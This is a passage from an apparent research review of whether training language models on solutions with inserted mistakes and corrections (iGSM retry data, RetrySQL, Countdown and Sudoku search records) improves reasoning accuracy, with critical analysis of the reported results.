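In the first error, the solution names the school daypacks in each film studio too early. Their number depends on the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio and the number of film studios at Central High, and the solution has computed neither yet. Two lines later, both values are known, and the same name begins a correct line. Whether a name is wrong depends on what the solution has already computed, so the model cannot succeed by learning a list of bad names. The number of dance studios at Riverview High, by contrast, cannot be computed before the end because it depends on the answer to the problem, and the solution does not need it.

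### Accuracy with equal amounts of text

All models within a family trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data saw fewer problems. Two other choices probably also favoured the models trained on clean data. The learning rate was the one that had worked best for clean data, and the program discarded any problem that did not fit into the context window. Because errors lengthened the solutions, this presumably removed more of the long problems from the data with errors.

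A parser checked every line of the models' solutions, so a right answer reached by a wrong route did not count. These are the percentages of correct solutions on the longest problems, with averages over all 30 test sets:

| Retry rate p | Medium, question last | Medium, question first | Hard, question last | Hard, question first | Average | Average with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 91.8 | – |
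| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 96.4 | – |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

The largest gain, from 78% to 94%, is on the medium problems with the question first. With 4,096 test problems, the standard error of this difference is about 0.7 points, so the choice of test problems cannot explain the gain. The averages understate the effect because they include tests where the clean models already scored 99% or more.

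Differences between neighbouring retry rates are less certain. For each score, Ye and colleagues trained two models from different random starting points, generated solutions from each in two ways, and reported the best of the four results. Scores in one column fall by nearly 3 points between p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, which may reflect variation between training runs. Their summary that more mistakes are better, within a reasonable range, fits the averages but not every test. They did not test retry rates above p = 0.5.

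Masking the wrong names made almost no difference to average accuracy, though it changed some individual scores by several points in both directions. For example, on the longest medium problems at p = 0.05, it lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 78.5% with the question last and raised it from 78.8% to 82.3% with the question first. Next-token training on the inserted errors did not make the model worse here by teaching it to write errors, even when there were as many of them as correct lines.

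The masked runs still trained the model to write BACK after a wrong name, because the mask covered only the name. The model could therefore learn from each inserted error as an example of a quantity that is not ready, whereas a clean solution gives examples only of quantities that are. This extra information could help the model make fewer mistakes, in addition to teaching it to repair them.

### How many errors the models make and repair

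Ye and colleagues counted how often the models wrote BACK to see whether they had learned to make mistakes. At p = 0.2 without masking, correct solutions contained fewer than 0.3 retries on average, even for long problems. At p = 0.5, they averaged between 2 and 4, and masking lowered that number. In wrong solutions, by contrast, the models retried repeatedly and still failed.

These counts allow a rough estimate of the error and repair rates. The clean model fails on 22% of the medium problems with 23 operations and the question last. Because it cannot take back a wrong name, this corresponds to about 0.25 errors per problem, assuming that errors are independent (the chance of making none is then e⁻⁰·²⁵, or 78%). By the same calculation, the model trained at p = 0.2 leaves about 0.09 errors per problem unrepaired. Adding its retries gives a total of less than 0.4 errors per problem. The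 published averages are too coarse to tell whether its error rate rose somewhat or fell.

The result at p = 0.5 is clearer. If most retries follow real errors, the unmasked model makes roughly ten times as many errors as the clean model. But it fails on only 6% of the problems, or about 0.07 unrepaired errors per problem, so it must repair at least about 97% of its errors. At this retry rate, the model picks up some of the mistakes in its training data, and its higher accuracy comes from repairing them. Masking is then useful because the model reaches the same accuracy with fewer retries.

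The retries add little to the length of an answer at test time, because each one consists of a name and a single token. This makes the comparison fairer than many others, in which the model with corrections writes much longer answers. The models also did not start computing quantities that the answer does not need, even though many of the inserted errors name such quantities. On problems of fixed length, correct solutions averaged at most 0.02 unnecessary operations at every retry rate. When the test questions were about a different quantity, the average was between about 0.1 and 0.7, compared with 0.15 to 0.52 for the clean models.

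### Why the models copy so few errors

A model that reproduced the error rate of the training text at p = 0.5 would write about one error per line. That would be more than a dozen errors in a solution as long as the 21-operation example that Ye and colleagues print, but the trained models wrote 2 to 4.

The explanation that Ye and colleagues give concerns how the probability is spread over the possible names. Suppose that c names would be correct at some point in the solution and w names would be wrong. If the program chooses evenly within each group, the training text assigns these probabilities to the next name:

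each correct name: (1 − p)/c

each wrong name: p/w

In their example, c = 2, w = 8 and p = 0.5, so each correct name has a probability of 25% and each wrong name has 6.25%. A model that drew names at random from this distribution would make an error half the time. But the tests used either greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or a search that also favours probable text. Under greedy decoding, the model picks a correct name as long as p is below w/(w + c), which is 0.8 in this example. Earlier work in the same series similarly found that models trained only on text with grammatical mistakes could still write correct text if the decoding favoured probable tokens.

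The margin can be smaller in practice. Near the end of a solution, few quantities may remain that are not ready, so each wrong name becomes more likely. The model also chooses one token at a time, so several wrong names that start with the same words can have a higher combined probability than a correct name. Either effect might explain some of the retries at p = 0.5.

All of this depends on the errors being random. If people or models tend to make the same mistake on a certain type of problem, the wrong step may be the most probable continuation, which greedy decoding would choose. The results with random errors are therefore weak evidence that masking is unnecessary for natural mistakes.

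### Whether the clean model only needs another try

The clean models may already have learned to detect their mistakes and lacked only the chance to retract them. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. They froze the clean model, gave it a partial solution up to the name of the next quantity, and trained the probe to predict whether that quantity was ready to be computed. Apart from a small adjustment to the model's input layer, the probe was linear, so most of the information had to be in the model already.

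The probe was right about 99% of the time over all quantities, but it was less accurate when the model had made an error. In the earlier paper by Ye and colleagues, it correctly classified the first wrong quantity in a failed solution as not ready in 57% to 77% of cases, depending on the test set. The internal state of a model trained only on correct solutions therefore often contains a detectable sign of an error as soon as the model has written the quantity's name. But the probe misses 23% to 43% of these first errors, so its overall accuracy overstates how well it detects them.

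In the next experiment, the probe checked each line as the clean model wrote it. If the probe detected an error, the program deleted the line and had the model generate another one at random, with at most ten retries per solution. Ye and colleagues also tried a perfect detector, which used the true dependencies, with limits of 10 and 50 retries. For comparison, they used beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once and continues the most probable ones. The table gives the better result where they tried several versions:

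| Method | Medium, 23 operations, question last | Hard, 32 operations, question last | Average of 30 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, greedy decoding | 76.8 | 82.8 | 91.5 |
| Clean model, beam search with 32 beams | 79.1 | 82.6 | 91.6 |
| Clean model, new try when the probe detects an error | 80.1 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| Clean model, perfect detector, up to 10 retries | 85.1 | 92.1 | 95.7 |
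| Clean model, perfect detector, up to 50 retries | 87.0 | 94.2 | 96.6 |
| Model trained on retry data, p = 0.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 |

Regeneration with the probe raised accuracy by only 2 or 3 points on the medium problems, and beam search was no better. Ye and colleagues summarise the gain from regeneration as a rise from 78% to 80%, and contrast it with 95% for training on retry data, a figure from a masked run. They conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from detecting them and trying again at random.

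The medium problems support this conclusion. Even with a perfect detector and 50 retries, the clean model fails on 13% of them, twice as many as the model trained on retry data. One likely reason is that deleting a wrong line returns the model to the same text as before, so it is just as likely to write the wrong name again. The model trained on retry data keeps the rejected name in its context and can write a different one.

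On the hard problems, the perfect detector with 50 retries does slightly better than unmasked retry data at p = 0.5, by 94.2% to 93.9% with the question last and by 95.2% to 93.7% with the question first. The clean model could evidently find the right step most of the time on these problems if its errors were reliably flagged, so the main obstacle was detection. This weakens the claim that repair is a fundamentally different skill. Retry data keeps its practical value, because a perfect detector needs access to the true dependencies, while a model trained on retry data needs no detector. Ye and colleagues did not report a majority vote over many independent solutions from the clean model, which would have been another natural baseline.

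### Differences from ordinary mathematics

The experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, and it shows that a model can benefit from errors without a stronger teacher. But its setting makes repair unusually easy. All errors are of one type and a few tokens long, and BACK follows immediately, so no wrong value enters a later calculation. In ordinary mathematics, a solver may misread the question, choose a bad method or make an arithmetic slip, and may notice only at the end.

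The inserted errors are also the same type that the models make. A program can generate matching errors when one type of mistake dominates and exact rules define it. Training on the inserted errors helped even though the match is incomplete. The program picks a random quantity that is not yet ready to compute, while the model's own mistakes presumably involve quantities that look ready.

The supply of problems was also unlimited. Training on the medium family used about 51 million windows of text, each with room for at least one problem and its solution, so losing some problems to make room for errors probably did little harm. For a developer with a few thousand problems, inserted errors need not displace any problems, but they do make each pass through the problems longer.

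### A partial replication with database queries

*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest independent test of the method. It applied the method to text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, using 9,135 training questions from the BIRD benchmark. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for each reference query, and a program then inserted errors into these steps. In the version that worked best, the program inserted at most one error before each correct step. Each error was a later step from the same solution, followed by a BACK token. Some of these steps might have been valid where they were inserted, so they may not all have been true errors.

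Unlike Ye and colleagues, they started with a pretrained model, OpenCoder, which has 1.5 billion parameters and had already seen a lot of code. They continued its pretraining with all weights trainable. On 1,534 test questions, accuracy (judged by the rows that each query returned) was as follows:

| Retry rate p | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 54.7 |
| 0.1 | 56.5 |
| 0.2 | 58.7 |
| 0.3 | 58.7 |
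| 0.4 | 56.8 |
| 0.5 | 57.6 |

All five models trained on retry data beat the one trained on clean data, but accuracy did not keep rising with the retry rate. The largest gain, 4.0 points, is a little over two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. Raczkowska and colleagues give much smaller margins of error, around 0.1 points, but these measure only how much the score varied when the same model answered the same questions five times. They also picked the best of four ways to insert errors, each tested at five retry rates, so the true gain is probably smaller than 4 points. On the questions that BIRD labels challenging, three of the five models did worse than the clean-data model.

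The comparison is also less strict than the one on iGSM, because both kinds of data used the same questions, so the retry versions contained more text per question. Raczkowska and colleagues suggest that they may have found smaller gains than Ye and colleagues because their dataset was small and fixed.

Before OpenCoder was trained on any errors, a probe of its internal state distinguished right steps from wrong ones with 82% balanced accuracy (the average of the probe's accuracies on right and wrong steps). This agrees with the iGSM finding that ordinary pretraining gives models some ability to detect errors.

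As further evidence that their model learned to correct itself, Raczkowska and colleagues report that it was less confident about the tokens just before BACK than about those just after. But the program chose the inserted errors at random, so a model that merely imitated the data would also be less certain about which error to write than about the correct step that followed. The pattern shows that the model learned the format, but not whether repairs caused the gain in accuracy. They also call the benefit of retry data a "universal law", a claim far broader than results on two tasks can support.

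*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) provides contrary evidence from small pretrained models fine-tuned on multiplication and Sudoku, with errors inserted into a fifth of the solutions. In the pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, a control on the smaller model showed that the corrections themselves caused the poorer recovery from errors. Neither experiment trained a model from scratch, so they do not directly contradict the iGSM result, but they suggest that it may not carry over to models that are already pretrained.

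## Synthetic school mathematics: adding repairs after pretraining, and using fake errors

In the iGSM experiments described so far, the training text contained repairs from the start. Most developers start with a model that someone else pretrained, so Ye and colleagues also tested whether retry data help when added after pretraining. They further trained models pretrained on error-free iGSM solutions, using retry data with p = 0.2 and either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

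For LoRA, they tried seven ranks from 4 to 256 on the query and value matrices, which help determine what each token takes from earlier ones. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors got twice the rank. These were long runs, with as many tokens as the pretraining for medium problems and half as many for hard ones, and the training curves had levelled off by the end. A shortage of examples therefore cannot explain the results, which are percentages of correct solutions:

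| Training | Average of 30 test sets | Medium, 23 operations, question last | Hard, 32 operations, question last | Hard, different quantity, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining only | 91.8 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| Then LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2 | 63.3 | 71.9 | 94.5 |
| Then LoRA, rank 4, with masking | 90.5 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 92.8 |
| Then LoRA, rank 128 | 92.1 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
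| Then LoRA, rank 128, with masking | 92.9 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 94.2 |
| Then full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 88.3 | 95.6 | 97.5 |
| Retry data from the start | 96.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 95.6 |

The worst LoRA result is in one of the two rank-4 rows, and the best is rank 128 with masking. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model pretrained on clean data cannot learn error correction through LoRA. But in the last column, where the test took a long, hard problem and asked about a different quantity, every LoRA model in the table beat the clean model, and one did slightly better than the model trained on retry data from the start. LoRA fine-tuning on retry data evidently helped somewhat, but it helped little or not at all on the longest problems.

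### Why masking matters here

In pretraining, masking the wrong names changed the average by at most 0.2 points. With LoRA, it made a difference of 5.3 points at rank 4 and just under 1 point at the two highest ranks.

A likely reason is that the clean model gives almost no probability to names that are not ready. Unmasked retry data at p = 0.2 push about a fifth of the probability onto such names, while the model must still rank the correct names first. Training from scratch can adjust all the weights to do both. A small addition to frozen weights may allow only a cruder change, such as blurring the model's distinction between quantities that are ready and those that are not, which it also needs for its correct steps. With masking, the model is not trained to write wrong names. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the gap shrinking as the rank grew.

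Ye and colleagues conjecture that LoRA gained so little, even with masking, because correcting a mistake takes larger changes to the weights than detecting one. After a mistake, they suggest, the model has to revise its internal computations to find an alternative. They argue that otherwise, simply regenerating a rejected line would have worked better. This argument has only partial support, because regeneration with a perfect detector did work about as well as retry data on the hard problems. Ye and colleagues did not examine the internal computations.

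A more mundane explanation is also possible: repair may require changes in weights that this version of LoRA left frozen. Ye and colleagues describe rank 256 as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning, because the model's internal vectors have only 768 entries. That is roughly true of the query and value matrices, which they adapted, but these hold only about a sixth of the weights in each layer of a standard GPT-2. The feed-forward part, which holds about two-thirds, stayed frozen.

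### Full fine-tuning as continued pretraining

Full fine-tuning reached 96.9%, with or without masking, so a model pretrained on clean data can still learn to repair errors later. But this run used tens of billions of tokens, as many as the original pretraining, whereas LEMA's GSM8K data had only a few million. Fine-tuning on this scale is, as Ye and colleagues call it, continued pretraining.

The fine-tuned model was no better than another model that Ye and colleagues pretrained on retry data for twice as long, so that both saw the same total amount of text. With enough training on all the weights, the order of clean and retry data seems to make little difference.

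The experiment doesn't include full fine-tuning on a modest amount of retry data, the option most developers would consider. The text-to-SQL experiment by Raczkowska and colleagues comes closer to this, with a small gain from a few thousand questions.

### Whether corrections belong in pretraining

Ye and colleagues "strongly discourage" fine-tuning as a way to teach error correction and recommend putting mistakes and corrections into the pretraining data. They write on a slide for ICLR that developers "must pretrain a model with mistakes". Their own full fine-tuning result contradicts the claim that pretraining on mistakes is necessary. Other work gives some support to the weaker claim that a small or low-compute fine-tuning stage is not enough.

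The closest parallel comes from biology. In *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify the amino acids in a peptide (a short protein) from mass spectrometer readings. They inserted a wrong amino acid into some training sequences, followed by a special token and the right one, and masked the error. Pretraining with errors in 60% of the sequences raised the share of fully correct peptides from 52% to 56%, averaged over nine species. With fine-tuning on the same kind of errors, the share was 51%, and the model never used the special token.

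This supports adding the errors early, but repair can explain only a little of the gain. The best model, trained with errors in 90% of its sequences, got 60% of peptides right. It used the special token in 4.5% of its answers, and only 12.7% of those uses corrected an error. It therefore made corrections in about 0.6% of answers, while the gain was 8 points. Zhang and colleagues also found less overfitting, because fresh errors in every batch stop the model from memorising sequences. The reduced overfitting probably accounts for more of the improvement.

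On a much larger scale, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only general text, while the other three got a fifth of their tokens from worked answers to questions in mathematics, code and science. All four then received SFT on long, carefully chosen reasoning examples. The general-text model averaged 34.0% even with twice as much SFT data, compared with 37.3% to 51.0% for the other three. After reinforcement learning, the best of those three scored 56.7%, compared with 37.9% for the general-text model.

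Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot make up for weak pretraining. However, doubling the SFT data does not match the 200 billion tokens of reasoning text that the other models had seen. The result also concerns reasoning text in general, which teaches mathematics and programming as well as any habit of correction. The model that gained least was pretrained on long traces from strong teacher models, the kind of text most likely to contain self-corrections. That dataset was also much smaller and less varied than the others, so the comparison is not evidence against corrections, but it is not evidence that they caused the gains either.

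### What current base models have already seen

The advice assumes a base model that has seen no corrections. Ye and colleagues had reason to assume this in 2024, because people usually delete the mistakes they notice in an article before anyone reads it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) later examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text used for pretraining, and found that backtracking and checking of results were both infrequent.

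Even models pretrained on ordinary text can correct some errors. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested 40 partly trained versions of the open OLMo-2 models on six sets of problems. The researchers showed each model a wrong chain of reasoning followed by the word "Wait". The model recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of model and problem set, and from one of its own errors at least once in 154. One recovery per problem set is a very low bar, although accuracy did rise with more pretraining. Without a prompt of this kind, the behaviour is rare. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained model reflected on its own work in about 0.6% of cases on a set of 500 MATH problems.

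Since then, developers have begun to add reasoning text well before SFT. The largest reasoning dataset that Akter and colleagues used has 336 billion tokens, and NVIDIA had assembled it for pretraining. They also note that such data increasingly appear in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and SFT, although most developers of leading models disclose little about what they use. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes one form of midtraining. A teacher model inserts thoughts into ordinary pretraining text, the student learns to predict both the text and the thoughts, and reinforcement learning then favours thoughts that lead to better continuations. Such thoughts need not contain mistakes, so it is hard to say how many repairs a current base model's training data contain.

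The amount of correction data needed may be small if reinforcement learning follows. Gandhi and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in checking, backtracking and planning, which is less than a four-thousandth of the retry text in the full fine-tuning run on iGSM. After reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, the model matched a Qwen model that had shown these habits from the start. A version trained on the same amount of text without these behaviours improved little. This is compatible with the iGSM result, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that appears only occasionally, whereas SFT alone has to make it reliable.

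The advice therefore applies less directly to current models than it did in 2024. A base model already trained on a good deal of self-correcting text may need only light fine-tuning to correct itself, so the failure of LoRA on iGSM predicts little about such a model. That failure is still a good reason for caution in using LoRA to teach kinds of repair that the base model has not seen, and in blaming the data when an experiment with LoRA finds no benefit.

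### Fake errors

Ordinary mathematics problems rarely come with a program that can generate true errors, so Ye and colleagues also tried two methods that add errors to a correct solution without requiring any understanding of the problem. As in the main experiment, they pretrained models from scratch on the resulting data.

In the first method, the program picks a random later step of the same solution, inserts its name too early and adds BACK. In the second, it inserts any quantity from the problem that the solution has not yet mentioned, whether or not the answer depends on it. The averages over the 30 test sets, where the clean model scored 91.8%, were as follows:

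| Retry rate p | True errors | Later step | Later step, with masking | Any unused quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 95.3 | 92.6 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 88.9 |

At low rates, the first method works about as well as true errors. This is encouraging for practical use because the method needs only a correct solution divided into steps. The second method also needs a list of the quantities in the problem, and it gains much less.

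At p = 0.5, both methods do worse than training on clean data. On hard problems with 32 operations and the question last, the first method reaches only 46% accuracy, compared with 84% for the clean model. Longer solutions cannot explain the drop, because true errors at the same rate lengthen solutions in much the same way and give the best results in the table.

### Why the first method collapses

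Some of the "errors" inserted by the first method are valid steps, which is an obvious possible explanation for its results. In a 21-operation problem from Ye and colleagues, the number of pineapples in each ice cream is 2 more than the number of grapes in each goat cheese. The solution computes the grapes first and the pineapples tenth. At any of the eight points in between, the method could insert the pineapples as an error, although the solver could already have computed them.

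A rough calculation shows how much confusion this causes. Suppose that a share k of the later steps is ready at some point, and that the solution takes the ready steps in random order. When the training text names a quantity that is ready, the chance that BACK follows is:

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

For k = 0.2, this is 2% at p = 0.1, 5% at p = 0.2 and 17% at p = 0.5, so the false signal grows quickly with the retry rate. Masking does not remove this signal, because BACK remains a training target, which is consistent with the finding that masking did not help. Ye and colleagues also found that models trained on fake errors retry more often than those trained on true errors.

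But mislabelled steps alone probably do not explain a fall to 75%. Even at p = 0.5, the chance of BACK after a ready quantity is below one half whenever k is below 1, so a model that always picks the most probable token would continue the calculation. And if it did retract a valid step, it could name the same quantity again with a few extra tokens.

Another possible cause is that the errors use too few names. The first method takes wrong names only from later steps, and just before the second-to-last step only one is available. At p = 0.5, that wrong name is then as likely as the right one in the training text. This could substantially lower accuracy in the unmasked runs, but masking should have prevented it, and accuracy with masking was just as low.

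The inserted names may also hint at the solution. Every fake error from the first method names a quantity that the answer needs, and at p = 0.5 the text contains about one such hint per step. A model could learn to rely on these hints instead of working out which quantities matter, and would then struggle on test problems, which have no hints. Masking would not help, because the model would still see the hints. The second method also inserts quantities that the answer does not need, which would make its hints less reliable and might explain why its accuracy declines less. Ye and colleagues could test this by inserting only later steps that are not yet ready. If accuracy at p = 0.5 recovered, the mislabelled steps would be the cause, rather than the hints.

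The collapse may also depend on how many errors accumulate. Raczkowska and colleagues allowed at most one error per correct step, which halves the average number of errors at p = 0.5, and their model still beat the one trained on error-free solutions at that rate.

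## Number and grid puzzles: full search records against shortest solutions

In the iGSM data, each error took up a few tokens and BACK followed immediately. A puzzle solver may instead follow a wrong branch for several steps before finding that it has no solution and returning to an earlier point. A program that solves puzzles by trial and error can record everything it tries, so researchers can train one model on these full search records and another on the successful steps alone.

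### One Countdown puzzle written two ways

In the number puzzle Countdown, the solver combines a few given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four numbers, each of which must be used exactly once. The first move combines one of 6 pairs by one of 4 operations, which gives 24 possibilities. The three numbers that remain allow 12 moves and the last pair allows 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible sequences of moves.

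One of their examples gives the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target 16. In shortened form, the two training texts are:

| Format | Training text |
|---|---|
| Full search record | 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22, 18. 22 − 11 = 11, leaving 18, 11. 18 − 11 = 7, not 16. 18 + 11 = 29, not 16. Back to 11, 22, 18. 18 − 11 = 7, leaving 22, 7. 22 − 7 = 15, not 16. 22 + 7 = 29, not 16. Back to 11, 22, 18. 22 ÷ 11 = 2, leaving 18, 2. 18 − 2 = 16. Goal reached. |
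| Successful steps only | 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22, 18. 22 ÷ 11 = 2, leaving 18, 2. 18 − 2 = 16. Goal reached. |

All the arithmetic in the record is correct. A step is wrong here if the remaining numbers can no longer produce the target, as after 22 − 11 = 11. The solver can see all the numbers from the start, so it could in principle avoid these errors, but only by working out the later steps in advance.

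### Stream of Search

The best-known result in favour of full records comes from *Stream of Search (SoS)* (April 2024). Gandhi, Lee and colleagues generated 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100, and used twelve simple programs to write the search records. Some programs followed one branch to its end before trying the next (depth-first search), while others kept several branches open at once (breadth-first search). The programs solved only 57% of the problems, and the failed searches stayed in the training data.

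The search model trained on these records, and the clean model trained on a correct solution to each of the 500,000 problems. Both had 250 million parameters and trained from scratch for 50,000 steps. Of 10,000 problems with new sets of numbers, the search model solved 51.3% and the clean model 25.7%, a gap too large for sampling noise to explain. The search model did better even though it saw only about 285,000 solved problems in training.

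However, although the comparison used equal problems and training steps, the search model trained on far more text, because a clean solution consists of three operations while a search record can run to thousands of tokens. The search model also wrote far more when answering. It visited 75 positions on average in its correct answers, and an answer counted as correct if a valid solution appeared anywhere in it.

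Gandhi and colleagues then used the search model's own answers to improve it in two ways. In the first, the model answered training problems, they kept 100,000 correct answers for fine-tuning, and they repeated the process three times, which raised accuracy to 55.6%. The second, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short answers, raised accuracy to 56.5%. The average number of positions in a correct answer fell to about 65 with both methods. Reinforcement learning also cut arithmetic errors per answer from 2.2 to 0.7, so some of its gain probably comes from better arithmetic rather than better search.

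The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the search programs had failed on. Each record came from only one of the programs, and another might have solved the same problem, so this may not be a large step beyond the training data. The models also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the programs could solve, which is a small effect but better evidence of new search methods. The team did not report the same self-improvement for the clean model.

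*Stream of Search* left open whether a model has to imitate the whole search. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), combines search records with correct solutions. It inserts the next step of a correct solution into one of the model's failed searches, cuts off what came after, and has the model continue searching from there. The model thus trains on its own mistakes, together with examples of how each could have led to a solution.

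Models trained on search records also seem to track whether they are making progress. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with only 3 million parameters on records of a six-number version of Countdown. Simple probes could read from its internal state whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be right. But pushing the internal state in the directions the probes had found did not consistently improve the answers. This fits the finding on iGSM that a model can contain a sign of an error without being able to use it.

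### Giving both models the same budget

A search model that visits 75 positions has many chances to reach the target, while the clean model in *Stream of Search* had one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, three attempts at q = 0.257 would solve 59% of problems, more than the search model's 51%. Real attempts help less, because the model tends to fail on the same hard problems each time. But many more than three clean solutions would fit in the length of one long search, so the original comparison gives little evidence about which training data are better for a given amount of computation.

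Qin and colleagues made this comparison directly, training small models from scratch with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For Countdown, a depth-first search program attempted 500,000 problems and again solved 57%. The clean model trained only on the roughly 285,000 solved problems, with the failed branches removed from the records. It therefore trained on no more solutions than the search model did, whereas the clean model in *Stream of Search* trained on more.

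At test time, the search model wrote a single record of up to 4,096 tokens. The clean model wrote many short solutions, with some randomness in its choices, and succeeded if any of them was correct. The researchers matched the two by computation instead of tokens, which favours short texts. The cost of writing T tokens has one part that grows with T and another that grows with its square, because every new token has to take all earlier ones into account:

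cost = aT + bT(T + 1)/2

By their formula, one search of 4,096 tokens with the Countdown model takes as much compute as about 23 solutions of 256 tokens each, although only 16 such solutions would contain the same number of tokens.

With equal computation, the clean model solved more Countdown problems, while the search model solved more Sudoku puzzles. At its full length, the Countdown search model solved 102 of 200 test problems (51%). Qin and colleagues show most of the gaps only as curves, but they describe the clean model as comparable to two improved search models, which solved 62% and nearly 70%. Its lead at large compute budgets was therefore probably between 10 and 20 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores on 200 problems is about 5 points, so a single lead of this size would not be overwhelming evidence, but the lead held at all the budgets and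 model sizes they tried. In Sudoku, the search model stayed ahead at every model size, although its advantage shrank as the budget grew.

The Countdown result depends on having a checker at test time to pick the correct solution out of many attempts. Checking a Countdown solution is easy because it only takes some arithmetic. When Qin and colleagues instead took the clean model's most common solution, the model did about as well as with a single attempt, partly because a Countdown problem can have several correct solutions, which split the vote. Repeated sampling may therefore not help a clean model in tasks where answers are hard to check.

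### How search records can hold a model back

One of two reasons Qin and colleagues give for the search model doing worse in Countdown is that it copies a poor search method. It tended to visit more dead ends on problems where the search program it learned from had visited more, and the two solved similar sets of problems. The clean model solved most of its problems within ten attempts, including many on which the program had needed far more. Enlarging the search model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve its results, while the clean model kept improving with size. The search model was already solving close to the 57% of problems that the search program could solve.

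Here the model clearly learned the errors as well as the repairs, whereas in iGSM, models trained on retry data copied few errors. This is likely because the errors inserted in iGSM were random, while a depth-first program always explores the same branches in the same order. If the first branch is a dead end, it is still the most probable continuation.

The researchers trained another model on a mixture of 32 search methods. This improved accuracy somewhat, bringing it close to the limit set by the mixture, but the clean model remained hard to outperform. Beresnev and colleagues avoid depending on one search program by taking their failed branches from an exact checker's labels.

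The other reason is that full records teach a model to write down steps it could do internally. To test this, Qin and colleagues shortened the records by leaving out one intermediate step. The resulting model solved 124 of the 200 problems instead of 102, about as many as the clean model. They say the new model solved every problem the old one did and more, but in their table it gained 41 problems and lost 19.

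Varied wrong attempts can also hurt when no search method connects them. In a side experiment in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B received SFT on Countdown answers. In one version, two or more random wrong expressions, each labeled "Incorrect", came before the right one. The model did better when trained without them. The paper suggests that the random expressions confused the model. They also gave it little to learn from, because no failed attempt influenced the next, whereas a search record shows which branches remain.

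### Why Sudoku favours the search record

The Sudoku boards were hard, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The search program first applied seven standard human techniques, then guessed a value for a cell and continued. In one printed example, a cell can hold either 3 or 9. The program tries 3, tries both values of another cell, gets stuck each time, then returns and enters 9. The clean version enters 9 without showing that it was a guess, so the clean model has to learn to predict the result of a search that is missing from its training text.

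Qin and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to search depth. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku leaves 50 to 60 cells to fill. As in the network of forks, each added step lowers the chance of guessing every step right in one attempt, but a solver that can go back keeps the steps that are already right.

They tested this explanation with a deeper Countdown and a shallower Sudoku. In the deeper Countdown, the solver gets eight numbers and must combine the first four to make the fifth, then combine the last four to make the target. The clean model's lead shrank, and in some cases the search model did better. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells on each board. This reduced the search model's lead among models with 38 million parameters, but the results for models with 17 million were unclear.

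These tests support the idea that depth matters, but the quality of the search program may matter too. The program solved about 98% of the Sudoku boards but only 57% of the Countdown problems. The search model therefore learned from a much more reliable program in Sudoku, where it could still improve with size. A Countdown search that always reached the target eventually would have been a useful additional control, although its longer records might not have fit in the model's context window.

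### What changes with reinforcement learning

These comparisons all stop after SFT, but developers now often follow it with reinforcement learning. Qin and colleagues trained both Countdown models further with reinforcement learning, on the same problems as before.

The search model improved at every token budget. With 4,096 tokens it solved nearly 70% of the test problems, more than the program it had learned from, and its errors no longer followed the program's. The clean model got much better at answering on the first attempt, solving 82 of 200 problems, but it could already solve all 82 at least once in 64 attempts. Its answers also became more alike, so extra attempts helped much less than before.

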